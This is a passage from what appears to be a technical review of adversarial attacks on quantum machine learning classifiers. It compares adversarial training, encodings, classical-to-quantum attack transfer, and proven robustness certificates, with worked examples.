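$$\min_\theta \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i) .$$

Lu and colleagues solve this by repeatedly drawing a random batch of training inputs, attacking them using the circuit's current angles, and adjusting the angles to lower the loss on the attacked inputs with their correct labels.

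Adding a trainable angle to the one-qubit classifier gives $f(x) = \cos(x + \theta)$. One round of adversarial training starts at $\theta = 0$, where an attack with a budget of 0.4 moves the input from 1.2 to 1.6. The output there is $-0.029$, so the label is wrong. The loss $-f$ has a slope of 1.0 in $\theta$ there, so a training step of size 0.1 gives $\theta = -0.1$. The output at 1.6 is now 0.071, and the label is right again. But the boundary has moved from 1.571 to 1.671, so inputs on the other side are easier to attack than before. Training therefore has to include attacked inputs from both classes and compute new attacks as the boundary moves.

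Lu and colleagues trained a ten-layer circuit on 20,000 clean digits and their adversarial versions. Accuracy on attacked test images rose from zero to above 98 per cent, and accuracy on clean images was equally high. Adding adversarial examples to the training data worked noticeably better than adding examples with random noise. The 98 per cent is hard to compare with their earlier results. The task cannot have been distinguishing 1s from 9s, because MNIST has fewer than 15,000 images of those digits, yet their four-digit circuit reached only 92 per cent on clean images with four times as many layers. The attack was also weaker, with three BIM steps of 0.05, half the step size used in the main digit tests.

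Ren and colleagues retrained their hardware classifier from scratch, with ten clean and ten adversarial images in each batch. After about 25 rounds of training, accuracy on both kinds was close to 100 per cent. For one adversarial image of a hand, the original circuit had output $-0.26$, while the retrained circuit output 0.18 and labelled the image correctly.

However, they had computed the adversarial images in advance, using the original classifier. The high accuracy shows that the circuit can learn to label these images, including versions of test images it had not trained on, but not how well it would resist a fresh attack. The retraining test on quantum kernels by Montalbano and Banchi has the same limitation.

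Neither study shows that the protection extends to attacks left out of training. Lu and colleagues warn that a retrained circuit does less well against other methods. They also expect it to resist white-box attacks better than query-only or transferred ones, because adversarial training can cause gradient masking. The classical network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD held up against later attacks, so the defence can generalise if the attack used in training is close to the worst case, though three steps of BIM may not be. When Tscharke and colleagues tested an adversarially trained quantum kernel model with 50 steps of PGD, they found almost no improvement.

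The defence also adds a lot of computation. The parameter-shift rule needs 520 circuits per image to compute the gradient for the 260 trainable angles in Ren and colleagues' classifier. Three attack steps on 256 pixels would need another 1,536 circuits, so each update would take about four times as long. Ren and colleagues avoided this by computing their attacks on a classical computer, which is possible only for circuits small enough to simulate.

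### Why the studies disagree about encodings

White-box attacks have succeeded against circuits with amplitude and angle encoding, with few and many layers, on classical and quantum data, and on processors with 10 and 20 qubits. West and colleagues found the same weakness in variational circuits trained on larger image datasets. It is much less certain which encoding is more fragile. Nowmi and colleagues conclude that amplitude encoding is, but Dowling and colleagues estimate that changing every pixel of an image moves an angle-encoded state further than an amplitude-encoded one.

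Most of this conflict comes from the number of inputs. Dowling and colleagues assume one qubit per pixel for angle encoding, whereas the angle circuits in Nowmi and colleagues' experiment had nine inputs. A change of 0.10 in each input moves the state by a trace distance of 0.15 per upload. The same change in each of 512 components gives a perturbation of length 2.26. If the attack acts on data already scaled to length 1 for amplitude encoding, the perturbation is more than twice as long as the input, and the trace distance can exceed 0.9. In that case, a collapse in accuracy is expected and reflects the size of the attack at least as much as the encoding.

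The final classical layer also complicates the comparison. At a budget of 0.01, one upload moves the angle-encoded state by only 0.015, yet accuracy on digits fell by half. Large weights in the classical layer can magnify small differences between expectation values, so some of the fragility may come from that layer rather than the quantum circuit.

To isolate the effect of the encoding, a comparison would use the same images and pixel budget for each encoding and backpropagate the attacker's gradient through the principal component analysis. It would also fix the number of uploads, because the depth of the angle circuits affected their robustness enough to reverse the ranking on malware.

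## Attacks carried over between classical and quantum models

The fifth premise of the robustness argument is that quantum models learn features that classical models do not, so attacks computed on a classical network do not disrupt those features. West and colleagues found in their 2022 benchmark that variational circuits largely resist attacks from classical networks, while Wendlinger and colleagues found in 2024 that such attacks can succeed. Much of this apparent conflict disappears when the results are compared separately for each encoding.

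### Transfer in one direction

West and colleagues simulated noiseless circuits on full-size images. They used ten qubits for the 28 by 28 greyscale images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and twelve for 32 by 32 colour images from CIFAR-10 and the Celeb-A portraits. Each greyscale task had ten classes, while the colour tasks were binary, separating ships from trucks in CIFAR-10 and black hair from any other hair colour in Celeb-A. All circuits used amplitude encoding, followed by at least 200 layers of trainable rotations and entangling gates.

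The classical models were a convolutional network with about a million parameters and ResNet18, a deeper standard network with about ten million. A 200-layer circuit on ten qubits has only 6,000, and the circuits were less accurate before any attack:

| | Convolutional network | ResNet18 | 200-layer circuit | 500-layer circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
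| CIFAR-10, two classes | 94.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Celeb-A | 81.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

The attacks were FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that needs no tuning. Each test used 250 images. Attacks computed on the convolutional network quickly reduced its accuracy and also worked on ResNet18, despite its different architecture. The 200-layer circuit kept reasonable accuracy even at perturbation budgets above 0.2.

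Attacks computed on the 200-layer circuit, by contrast, fooled both classical networks as well as the circuit itself. They also fooled a separately trained 500-layer circuit, though less reliably. The three attack methods gave similar results.

### The explanation by learned features

West and colleagues explain the asymmetry in terms of non-robust features, a concept from classical machine learning. These are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Classical networks tend to learn the same non-robust features independently, which is why attacks transfer between them. In their account, the quantum circuits rely on different features.

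Their evidence is the appearance of the perturbations. Attacks on the classical networks produced fine patterns that mean nothing to a person. Attacks on the circuits filled the gap between trouser legs, added sleeves to a T-shirt, or lightened someone's hair. These changes move an image towards a different true label, so they could mislead any model that has learned something about trousers or sleeves.

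A four-pixel example shows how this can produce transfer in only one direction. Suppose that near some image the circuit's output changes with the sum of the pixels, a coarse feature, while the classical network also uses a fine pattern of alternating signs:

$$q = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4, \qquad c = 3x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - x_4 .$$

An attacker with a budget of 0.1 wants to lower the outputs. The attack on the classical network changes the pixels by $(-0.1, +0.1, -0.1, +0.1)$, which lowers $c$ by 0.8 and leaves $q$ unchanged. The attack on the circuit lowers every pixel by 0.1, which lowers both $q$ and $c$ by 0.4. If both outputs start at 0.3, the classical attack fools only the classical network, while the attack on the circuit fools both models. The circuit is no safer in this example, since an attack with the same budget fools it. The classical attack fails on the circuit because it uses the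 whole budget on a pattern that does not affect $q$.

West and colleagues go further and propose a category of "classically intractable features", which classical networks cannot find and therefore cannot target. Their experiment does not establish that the circuits used any such features, since every circuit was simulated on a classical computer. The quadratic form that an amplitude circuit computes for 784 pixels also has only 307,720 coefficients, which is fewer than the number of parameters in the convolutional network. Training may have led the convolutional network to different features even if it was able to learn the circuit's.

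Attacks on classical models can also produce meaningful perturbations. After West and colleagues adversarially trained the convolutional network, attacks on it began to show systematic shapes that reminded them of the attacks on quantum circuits.

### Adversarial training and detection by disagreement

Adversarial training helped the circuits much less. West and colleagues retrained the 200-layer circuit on batches in which half the images had three-step PGD perturbations, with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Its accuracy barely changed against attacks computed on the convolutional network or the 500-layer circuit. It improved clearly against attacks computed on the original 200-layer circuit, though not to its accuracy on clean images, and the training budget made little difference to this improvement.

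These results suggest that the retrained circuits learned to handle attacks aimed at their predecessor without becoming much harder to fool in general. West and colleagues suspect that ordinary training had already led the circuits to similar features. Another possible reason is that these circuits can produce only quadratic boundaries, while robustness may require more complicated ones.

West and colleagues also propose using the asymmetry to detect attacks. A classical network and a circuit classify the same image, and a disagreement signals a possible attack. They tested this on 1,000 clean Fashion-MNIST images and 1,000 attacked with various methods and strengths. ResNet18 and the 500-layer circuit disagreed on 795 of the attacked images and 234 of the clean ones. With the convolutional network in place of ResNet18, the counts were 736 and 227.

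The false alarms happen mostly because the circuit is only 74 per cent accurate, and West and colleagues present the detector as a concept that needs more accurate circuits. The detector would be hard to use at these rates. If one image in 100 were an attack, a stream of 10,000 images would produce about 80 correct alarms and 2,300 false ones.

The detector has a second weakness that a more accurate circuit would not remove. It raises no alarm when both models make the same mistake, and attacks computed on the circuits also fooled the classical networks. In a two-class task, the models always agree when both are fooled. An attacker who can simulate or imitate the circuit could therefore target both models at once.

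### Where classical attacks succeeded

Wendlinger and colleagues designed their images so that meaningful perturbations could be distinguished from noise. Each image was 16 by 16 pixels and showed one of four simple shapes, such as a horizontal bar or a cross. An attacker who wants to turn the horizontal bar into a cross should add a vertical bar, and changes elsewhere have no visual meaning. The training set had 1,000 images and the test set 200.

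They simulated two circuits with 8 qubits and 32 layers. One used amplitude encoding. The other used re-upload encoding, which fed each pixel in three times and multiplied it by a trainable weight each time. The classical models were a small, 1,024-parameter convolutional network and a Fourier network. The Fourier network adds up sines and cosines of weighted sums of the pixels, with trainable weights and coefficients, so its output has the same mathematical form as a re-upload circuit's. All four models classified clean images almost perfectly.

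With a budget of 0.1, PGD attacks computed on the Fourier network cut the re-upload circuit's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Attacks computed on the re-upload circuit worked less well against the Fourier network. Attacks transferred poorly between the amplitude circuit and every other model, in both directions. White-box attacks damaged all the models, although the convolutional network kept a relatively high accuracy at this budget. Wendlinger and colleagues think its small number of parameters may be the reason.

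The perturbations don't fit the learned-features explanation. Every attack added some version of the missing bar, but attacks on the quantum models also scattered noise over parts of the image that should not matter. The amplitude circuit had the noisiest perturbations. In the earlier benchmark by West and colleagues, by contrast, the perturbations were meaningful for amplitude circuits and noisy for classical networks.

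### Steepness, longer training and the weight penalty

Wendlinger and colleagues also trained re-upload circuits with the penalty on encoding weights that Berberich and colleagues proposed. They calculated a Lipschitz bound for most of their models.

| Model | Bound after 20 epochs | Bound after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload, no penalty | 73.11 | 106.33 |
| Re-upload, penalty 0.1 | 18.18 | 19.77 |
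| Re-upload, penalty 0.2 | 13.50 | 11.83 |
| Fourier network | 25.38 | not reported |
| Convolutional network | 20.24 | not reported |

Without the penalty, longer training made the re-upload circuit easier to fool, both with attacks computed on the circuit itself and with attacks transferred from the Fourier network. Perturbations computed on the circuit also became noisier and transferred less well to the Fourier network. Clean accuracy had passed 99 per cent within ten epochs, so the extra training brought little benefit while the encoding weights kept growing.

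The penalty reduced all these effects. Penalised circuits resisted attacks from the Fourier network better, and attacks computed on them transferred better to that network. Wendlinger and colleagues infer that a penalised circuit concentrates on features that really distinguish the classes. Their results are consistent with the idea that coarse, meaningful perturbations transfer well, but they found such perturbations in circuits with small weights, not in quantum models as a group.

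The bounds are less useful for ranking quantum models against classical ones because they come from three different methods, and the bound for the convolutional network may be looser than the bound for the Fourier network. All of them refer to the Euclidean length of a perturbation. If each of the 256 pixels may change by $\epsilon$, that length can reach $16\epsilon$, so even the lowest 20-epoch bound allows an expectation value to change by $13.50 \times 16\epsilon = 216\epsilon$. The winning expectation value can lead another by at most 2, and a perturbation can change both. The bound therefore cannot guarantee that a prediction stays the same for budgets above about 0.005, and the attacks used 0.1.

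### What separates the two studies

| | West and colleagues | Wendlinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Four standard sets, up to 3,072 values per image | Four drawn shapes, 256 pixels |
| Circuits | 10 or 12 qubits, at least 200 layers | 8 qubits, 32 layers |
| Clean accuracy of the circuits | 74 to 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Classical attacks on amplitude circuits | Mostly fail | Mostly fail |
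| Classical attacks on re-upload circuits | Not tested | Succeed from the Fourier network |
| Attacks from amplitude circuits on classical networks | Succeed | Mostly fail |

Amplitude circuits resisted classical attacks in both studies, and the classical attack that succeeded was on a re-upload circuit. The encoding is therefore the first explanation to consider for the conflict.

A re-upload circuit can be far steeper than an amplitude circuit, so even a badly aimed perturbation may change its output a lot. An amplitude circuit's output changes by at most $2/\|x\|$ per unit of perturbation length, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the image vector. For an image with 50 white pixels on a black background, this bound is 0.28, compared with 73.11 for the unpenalised re-upload circuit. But the amplitude circuit was still vulnerable to white-box attacks with the same budget, so its low steepness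 can't be the whole explanation, and the direction of the perturbation must matter too.

The direction in which attacks transfer depends on how closely the model used to craft them resembles the target. The Fourier network and the re-upload circuit compute functions of the same form, so they are likely to learn similar features. No classical model in either study had the quadratic form of an amplitude circuit, so attacks may have failed to transfer to these circuits only because the attackers used the wrong type of classical model.

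Encoding does not explain why attacks from amplitude circuits fooled classical networks in one study and not in the other. Wendlinger and colleagues' small convolutional network resisted even attacks designed against it, but their Fourier network and re-upload circuit did not. The training data may be part of the reason. A quadratic function of 256 pixels has 32,896 coefficients, and 1,000 images of four simple shapes may leave many of them undetermined. Training could then leave arbitrary weights on pixels that carry no information, and attacks would exploit those weights by scattering noise across the image. Nobody has tested this by training the same amplitude circuit on both kinds of image.

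### Radio signals and a residual network

Later experiments mostly repeat the one-way pattern for amplitude circuits. In *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, Wu, Adermann and colleagues (2023) trained circuits to identify how radio signals were modulated. They encoded 256 signal values in 8 qubits and used 30 trainable layers. In a task with three types of modulation, the circuit was 81.2 per cent accurate and a convolutional network was 96.7 per cent accurate.

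PGD attacks computed on the circuit reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 43.4 per cent, while those computed on the convolutional network barely affected the circuit. FGSM attacks and universal perturbations showed the same asymmetry. White-box attacks again succeeded against the circuit. At equal strength, they reduced its accuracy slightly less than the convolutional network's, but the circuit still failed as the attacks grew stronger.

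Wu and colleagues also tried replacing exact amplitude encoding, which took 973 gates on average, with a trained five-layer circuit that approximates the same state using 155. Accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points, but resistance to transferred attacks persisted, which suggests that it does not depend on preparing the state exactly. The resistance also persisted under simulated depolarising noise of strength 0.02, although clean accuracy fell sharply.

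They compared how easy the perturbations were to notice, using a statistical test of whether an attacked signal's values were distributed similarly to those of some real signal. At the highest strength listed for PGD, where the perturbation had about 3 per cent of the signal's power, the test flagged 2.4 per cent of signals attacked through the circuit and 28.1 per cent of those attacked through the convolutional network. An attacker might therefore prefer a circuit as the surrogate even when the target is classical. For universal perturbations, the test flagged more of the signals attacked through the circuit, but the difference was smaller.

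*A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (Khatun, Karim and Usman, 2026) tests a circuit that can partly bypass some of its layers. The circuit reached 80 per cent accuracy on all ten MNIST digits. White-box FGSM attacks quickly reduced this accuracy, while attacks generated on a classical network had little effect. Khatun et al. suggest that the bypasses contribute to this robustness, but they did not attack the same circuit without them. Amplitude encoding is at least as likely an explanation, since other circuits that use it show the same pattern. They also used only FGSM, the weakest attack in the earlier benchmark.

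These experiments extend the result to other data and circuit designs, but they are not fully independent replications because Muhammad Usman co-authored both studies and the 2022 benchmark. The literature is also not unanimous. *Adversarially Robust Quantum Transfer Learning* (2025) notes in its overview of earlier work that another study successfully transferred attacks from classical models to quantum ones.

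### A linear surrogate for a quantum circuit

The most informative follow-up comes from the same research group and shows classical attacks succeeding against amplitude circuits. Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026), in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, studied a circuit whose output does not change when the image rotates in steps of 45 degrees. The circuit samples the image at eight points on each of several hundred concentric rings and encodes the samples as amplitudes. If $x_{r,\alpha}$ is the sample at position $\alpha$ on ring $r$, the output can depend on the image only through the correlations

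$$C_{r,r'}(\Delta) = \sum_{\alpha=0}^{7} x_{r,\alpha}\,x_{r',\alpha-\Delta} ,$$

apart from the overall scaling of the state. A rotation moves all the samples along their rings together, so these sums stay the same.

The correlations include the average brightness of each ring, since adding $C_{r,r'}(\Delta)$ over all eight values of $\Delta$ gives 64 times the product of the two rings' averages. To test how much the circuit used these averages, Krumtünger and colleagues shuffled the samples within each ring, which preserves the averages and destroys most of the other structure. Accuracy fell only from 98 to 84 per cent on microscope images with ten classes, but from 84 to 35 per cent on MNIST without the digit 9. The circuit therefore relied heavily on ring averages for the first task and much less for the second.

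They then attacked the circuit with perturbations computed on four classical models. A linear classifier and a network with one hidden layer took the ring samples as input, while a convolutional network and ResNet18 took the original image. Attacks from the linear classifier were highly effective, even on some tasks where it was not very accurate. Attacks from the two image networks were weaker on every dataset. The circuit was least robust on the tasks where it relied most on ring averages, and the linear classifier relied mainly on the same averages.

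This result changes the explanation for the earlier failures of transfer. ResNet18 is a much more powerful classifier than a linear model, but it was the worse surrogate. The linear model helped the attacker more because it received the data in the same form as the circuit. Amplitude encoding did not protect the circuit once the attacker had such a model.

The linear attack was stronger than it would be in practice because the linear classifier's perturbations changed the ring samples directly. For two of the five datasets there were twice as many samples as pixels, so most changes to the samples do not correspond to any change in the image. An attacker who controls only the image would therefore have less freedom. One could test such an attack by including the sampling step in the surrogate and computing its gradient with respect to the pixels.

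Krumtünger and colleagues also defended the circuit by altering the measurement so that ring averages no longer contribute to the output. This made the circuit more robust to attacks from all four surrogates and reduced clean accuracy less than adversarial training did. However, the surrogates were not adapted to the change, and attacks from the linear one still mainly targeted a feature that the circuit no longer used. An attacker who knew about the defence could subtract the ring averages before training the surrogate. Only a test with such an attacker, or with white-box attacks, would show whether the circuit had become harder to fool.

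### An attacker who chooses a better surrogate

A failed transfer attack depends on the surrogate as much as on the target. Suppose FGSM uses a surrogate whose gradient has the right sign for a share $p$ of the pixels, and that all pixels affect the target equally. To first order, the correct changes push the output one way and the wrong ones push it back, so the transferred attack is

$$2p - 1$$

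times as strong as a white-box attack. With 55 per cent of the signs right, it has only a tenth of the strength, and the target will seem robust. With 75 per cent right, it has half the strength, so twice the budget has the same effect. The decision boundary is equally close in both cases.

The attackers in the 2022 benchmark used ordinary image networks, but training a circuit of their own would have been a better option. West and colleagues showed that attacks computed on one circuit also fool a separately trained one, and circuits with 10 or 12 qubits are small enough to simulate classically. This attack requires knowledge of the encoding and similar training data, but not the target's trained angles or a quantum computer.

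An attacker who can query the target can also fit a classical model to its outputs, using the same quadratic form as an amplitude circuit. For a colour image with 3,072 values, the number of coefficients rises to about 4.7 million, which is large but grows only as the square of the image size. For re-upload circuits, the Fourier network is an effective surrogate even without queries.

An attacker who does not know the encoding could try several surrogates and submit an adversarial example from each, since only one needs to work. The attacker could also attack the average loss of several surrogates to find a perturbation that does not depend on the peculiarities of one model.

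The premise would be stronger for a circuit whose features no classical model could reproduce. Krumtünger and colleagues suggest that truly different robustness may require a circuit that classical computers cannot simulate, or data that are themselves quantum. West and colleagues also expect larger circuits to resist classical attacks better. For ordinary images, larger circuits with amplitude encoding would still not have features that classical models cannot reproduce, because their outputs remain quadratic functions of the pixels. An attacker who measures the device's own gradients, or uses queries to search for its decision boundary, does not need the quantum and classical models to share features.

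## Proven guarantees and their conditions

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate also rules out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The certificates for quantum classifiers all rely on the fact that no measurement can reliably tell two nearly identical quantum states apart. So if a classifier's output for one state is far from the decision boundary, states close to that one must get the same label. A linear classical model with bounded inputs also has a margin and a limited slope, so it may have similar guarantees.

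### The margin as a safe distance

Dowling and colleagues begin with weak perturbations. Let $\rho$ be the encoded state of an input $x$, and let $Z_U = U^\dagger Z U$ be the measurement operator carried back through the trained circuit, with outcomes $\pm1$. The output is then $f(x) = \operatorname{Tr}(Z_U\rho)$. Their Theorem 1 guarantees the same label for every state $\sigma$ with

$$\|\rho-\sigma\|_1 < |f(x)| .$$

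The trace norm on the left is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of $\rho-\sigma$, which is twice the trace distance.

The proof bounds the change in the output, which is $\operatorname{Tr}[Z_U(\rho-\sigma)]$. Since $Z_U$ has only the eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$, each eigenvalue of $\rho-\sigma$ contributes at most its absolute value, so the change is at most $\|\rho-\sigma\|_1$. A change smaller than $|f(x)|$ cannot change the sign of the output.

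For the one-qubit classifier, changing the input by $\Delta$ changes the encoded state by $2\sin(\Delta/2)$ in trace norm. At $x=1.2$, the output is 0.362, so the theorem certifies every change below 0.364. The simple slope argument certified changes below 0.362, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.371.

Dowling and colleagues trace this protection to the fact that no quantum operation can make two states easier to distinguish. They present it as a guarantee that classical machine learning lacks, which is fair for deep neural networks, where each layer can stretch a small difference between two inputs. But some classical models have the same guarantee, because the proof uses only the fact that $f$ is linear in $\rho$ and has bounded coefficients. If a classical model takes a probability distribution $p$ and outputs $\sum_i w_i p_i$ with weights between $-1$ and 1, changing the input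 to $p'$ changes the output by at most $\sum_i |p_i-p'_i|$, which is the same theorem for diagonal matrices.

The theorem covers perturbations of the quantum state. Extending it to perturbations of the input data requires a bound on how far they move the encoded state. For angle encoding of $N$ features, each changed by at most $\epsilon$, that bound is about $\sqrt N\epsilon$, so the permitted change per feature shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

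A linear classifier's guarantee is at least as good here, and can be better. If its weight vector has length 1, a budget of $\epsilon$ per feature also changes its output by at most $\sqrt N\epsilon$. With features between $-1$ and 1, its output can be as large as $\sqrt N$, whereas the quantum output cannot exceed 1. At best, the linear classifier is therefore safe for budgets close to 1, however many features it has. Its margins on real data will be smaller, but its guarantee need not shrink as the images get larger.

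### Margins after training

Theorem 1 is of little use if most outputs are close to zero, but Dowling and colleagues argue that successful training keeps the average of $y f(x)$ from being close to zero. This product is positive when the predicted label is correct. With enough training examples, its average on new data from the same distribution cannot be much lower than on the training set.

For example, suppose the training average is 0.6 and a generalisation bound limits the drop on new data to 0.1. New inputs then have an average of at least 0.5. Because no output exceeds 1, at least three eighths of them must have a margin above 0.2 on the correct side. The rest could have almost no protection. If half the inputs had an output of 1 and the other half were just above zero, the average would be about 0.5 and the model would label every input correctly, but a very small perturbation could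 be enough to change the labels of the second half.

The argument assumes that training succeeds, that there are enough examples for a circuit of that size, and that the clean input comes from the training distribution. The attacked input need not, because the theorem requires a margin only at the clean input. A circuit on a barren plateau fails the first assumption. None of these assumptions concerns quantum mechanics, and the same reasoning applies to a classical linear model. Support vector machines go further by maximizing the smallest margin on the training set.

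### Strong attacks on a few inputs

With amplitude encoding, Theorem 1 already covers attacks that change a few features by a large amount. If an image's pixel vector has Euclidean norm 28, changing one pixel by 1 moves the state by a trace distance of at most 0.036 and the output by at most 0.071. Changing ten pixels by 1 each moves the output by at most 0.23.

With angle encoding, a large change to one feature can turn its qubit into an orthogonal state, so Theorem 1 gives no protection. Theorem 2 instead asks whether the measurement notices that qubit. Let the unitary $W$ represent the attack, acting only on the qubits of the altered features. If $W$ commutes with $Z_U$, the attack has no effect on the output. The out-of-time-ordered correlator (OTOC) measures how far two operators are from commuting. In a form that is zero when they commute,

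$$C = 1 - \frac1d \operatorname{Re}\operatorname{Tr}\big(W^\dagger Z_U W Z_U\big), \qquad d = 2^n .$$

In a shallow circuit, $Z_U$ acts only on a few qubits near the measured one, so $C$ is zero for attacks on other qubits. As the circuit gets deeper, $Z_U$ spreads over more qubits, which physicists call "scrambling", and $C$ grows.

Theorem 2 bounds the effect of the attack for random input states, and a simpler version shows how the bound depends on $C$. The attack changes the output by the expectation value of $A = W^\dagger Z_U W - Z_U$, and the square of this change is at most the expectation value of $A^2$. If the input states average to the maximally mixed state, the mean of that expectation value is $\operatorname{Tr}(A^2)/d = 2C$, so the average change in output is at most $\sqrt{2C}$, or 0.1 when $C = 0.005$.

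The random-state assumption seriously limits the guarantee. A bound on an average over random states does not bound the result for a particular image. If the states are spread over the whole state space, their outputs are so close to zero that even a tiny change can flip the label.

An attacker can also choose which features to change. If the output is $\cos x_1$, the circuit does not scramble, and only the first feature affects the output. Adding $\pi$ to that feature reverses every label. The guarantee therefore protects the classifier from changes to features it hardly uses.

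A linear model has a simpler version of this guarantee, with no assumption about randomness. If its features lie between 0 and 1, changing any $k$ of them moves the output by at most the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights, whatever the input. Spreading the output's dependence over many features makes a linear model safer but may make a scrambling circuit more fragile. If the output is $\cos x_1\cos x_2\cdots\cos x_N$, changing any one feature can reverse the label.

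### One perturbation for every input

Universal attacks, which add the same perturbation to every input, are especially easy to construct for Clifford circuits. Clifford circuits use only a restricted set of gates, such as the Hadamard, phase and controlled-NOT gates. A Pauli measurement carried back through a Clifford circuit becomes a single product of Pauli matrices, for example $\sigma_z\otimes\sigma_x\otimes 1\otimes\sigma_z$. Dowling and colleagues show as a corollary that these circuits always have a universal attack.

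With angle encoding, one altered feature is enough. The Pauli product in the example has the output

$$f(x) = \cos x_1 \,\sin x_2\, \cos x_4 .$$

Adding $\pi$ to any one of $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_4$ reverses the sign of the output for every input. If the product contained $\sigma_y$, the output would be zero for all inputs encoded with $R_y$ rotations, so the circuit could not classify them. A shift of $\pi$ is large, however, and an encoder that accepts only values from 0 to $\pi$ would reject almost every input attacked this way.

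A Clifford circuit can scramble as thoroughly as any other, because the Pauli product may cover all the qubits. Scrambling alone therefore does not prevent universal attacks. Dowling and colleagues look instead at local-operator entanglement. To define it, divide the qubits into two groups and write the measurement operator as a sum of products,

$$Z_U = \sum_k s_k\, A_k\otimes B_k ,$$

with as few terms as possible. The local-operator entanglement is the entropy of the squared coefficients $s_k^2$, scaled to add up to 1. It is zero for a single Pauli product and large when the sum needs many terms of similar weight. In circuits that they call chaotic, it grows in proportion to the depth.

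A two-qubit example shows why extra terms hinder the attacker. Suppose a classifier measures both qubits and averages the first result, the second result and their product. With angle encoding, its output is

$$f(x) = \tfrac13\big(\cos x_1 + \cos x_2 + \cos x_1\cos x_2\big) .$$

A perturbation would have to reverse all three terms to reverse this output for all inputs. Reversing the first two requires shifting both features by $\pi$, which leaves the third unchanged, so no fixed perturbation can reverse all three. A chaotic circuit has exponentially many terms to reverse.

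But a proof that excludes exact reversal would not exclude every successful attack. In this example, adding $\pi$ to both inputs changes about 74 per cent of the labels if the inputs are uniformly random over the full circle.

The analytic results of Dowling and colleagues, including Theorem 3, hold under a stronger condition than a universal attack has to satisfy. They conjecture that chaotic circuits resist universal attacks in general, and numerical tests on a realistic classifier model support this. The peer-reviewed version, published in *npj Quantum Information* in January 2026, still marks the claim as a conjecture.

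The conjecture covers angle encoding and its dense variant, which stores two features per qubit, but not amplitude encoding. The earlier experiments in which universal perturbations fooled amplitude-encoded circuits therefore neither contradict nor support it. Tests with strong universal attacks on trained, angle-encoded circuits would be more informative.

With angle encoding, the conditions of the two theorems also conflict because chaotic circuits scramble information, so a circuit designed to resist one kind of attack loses the guarantee against the other. Strongly chaotic circuits also tend towards the randomness that causes barren plateaus. To be useful, such a circuit would have to keep its outputs large enough to read, and Theorem 3 does not show that training can achieve this.

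A universal perturbation, which is the same for every input, adds the same amount to every output of a linear model $w\cdot x + b$. If it pushes one correctly labelled class towards the decision boundary, it moves the other further away. A universal perturbation therefore cannot reduce the model's accuracy below 50 per cent if the two classes are equally common and the model initially labels them all correctly. The proof doesn't rely on a conjecture, but the guarantee is weak because a model that gives every input the same label also has 50 per cent accuracy.

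### The best certificate from outcome probabilities

Theorem 1 certified slightly less than the true distance in the one-qubit example because it assumes that an attacker could always move the output as fast as the trace norm allows. Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020) had already derived the same bound in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, and improved on it by accounting for the probabilities at the clean input.

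A quantum classifier can be used as a statistical test to decide whether a given state is the clean state $\sigma$ or the attacked state $\rho$. The test is to run the classifier and conclude "attacked" whenever the outcome is not the original label. If the original label has probability $p_A$ on the clean state, this test gives a false alarm with probability $1-p_A$.

Quantum theory gives the lowest possible rate of missed attacks for any test with the same false-alarm rate as the classifier. If even the best such test misses the attack more than half the time, so does the classifier. The classifier misses an attack when it returns the original label, so that label still has a probability above one half and the prediction does not change.

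For two classes and pure states, the condition becomes

$$|\langle\psi_\sigma|\psi_\rho\rangle|^2 > \tfrac12 + \sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)} .$$

At $x=1.2$, $p_A$ is 0.681 and the squared overlap has to exceed 0.966. The encoded states for 1.2 and $1.2+\Delta$ satisfy this for all $\Delta$ up to 0.371, the full distance to the boundary. The gain over Theorem 1 is small for inputs near the boundary and largest for confident predictions:

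| Output $f$ | Safe trace distance, Theorem 1 | Safe trace distance, hypothesis testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.362 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.447 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.707 |

Weber and colleagues prove that the condition is tight for two classes. If an attacked state violates it, some classifier with the same probability $p_A$ on the clean state gives the two states different labels. A stronger result holds for a noiseless circuit that measures one qubit, whose own decision boundary lies at exactly this distance. The clean state splits into a part that gives $+1$ and a part that gives $-1$, and the nearest state on the boundary combines these parts in equal proportions.

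That nearest state need not encode any input, so the certificate can greatly underestimate robustness against an attacker who controls only the classical data.

The owner has to estimate $p_A$ from shots. Weber and colleagues subtract a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2N}$ from the frequency observed after $N$ shots, so that the certificate is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. The following figures are for $\alpha = 0.001$ and an observed frequency equal to the true probability. At $x = 1.2$, 100 shots are too few to certify any change, 1,000 shots are enough to certify a change of 0.247, and 10,000 shots are enough for 0.331. For a typical output on a 20-qubit barren plateau, certifying any change at all would take about 14 million shots.

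The same formula also applies with the roles of the clean and attacked states reversed. If a user receives only a noisy state but knows that its fidelity with the intended state is high enough, the user can conclude that the intended state would have received the same label. With $p_A = 0.681$, a fidelity of 0.97 would be enough, but 0.95 would not.

According to Weber and colleagues, quantum certificates differ from classical ones in their source of randomness. A classical certificate based on hypothesis testing has to add noise to the input, because an ordinary neural network always gives the same output for the same input. Quantum measurements supply probabilities without added noise. Linear classifiers do not need added noise either, because the distance from an input to their boundary is exactly $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$, which anyone who knows the weights can calculate without repeated measurements.

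### Verifying a known circuit

*Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers* (2020), by Guan, Fang and Ying, takes a different route to a similar certificate. It measures a perturbation by the fidelity distance $1-F$, where $F$ is the squared overlap for pure states. In their 2026 review, Guan and Ying state the bound as

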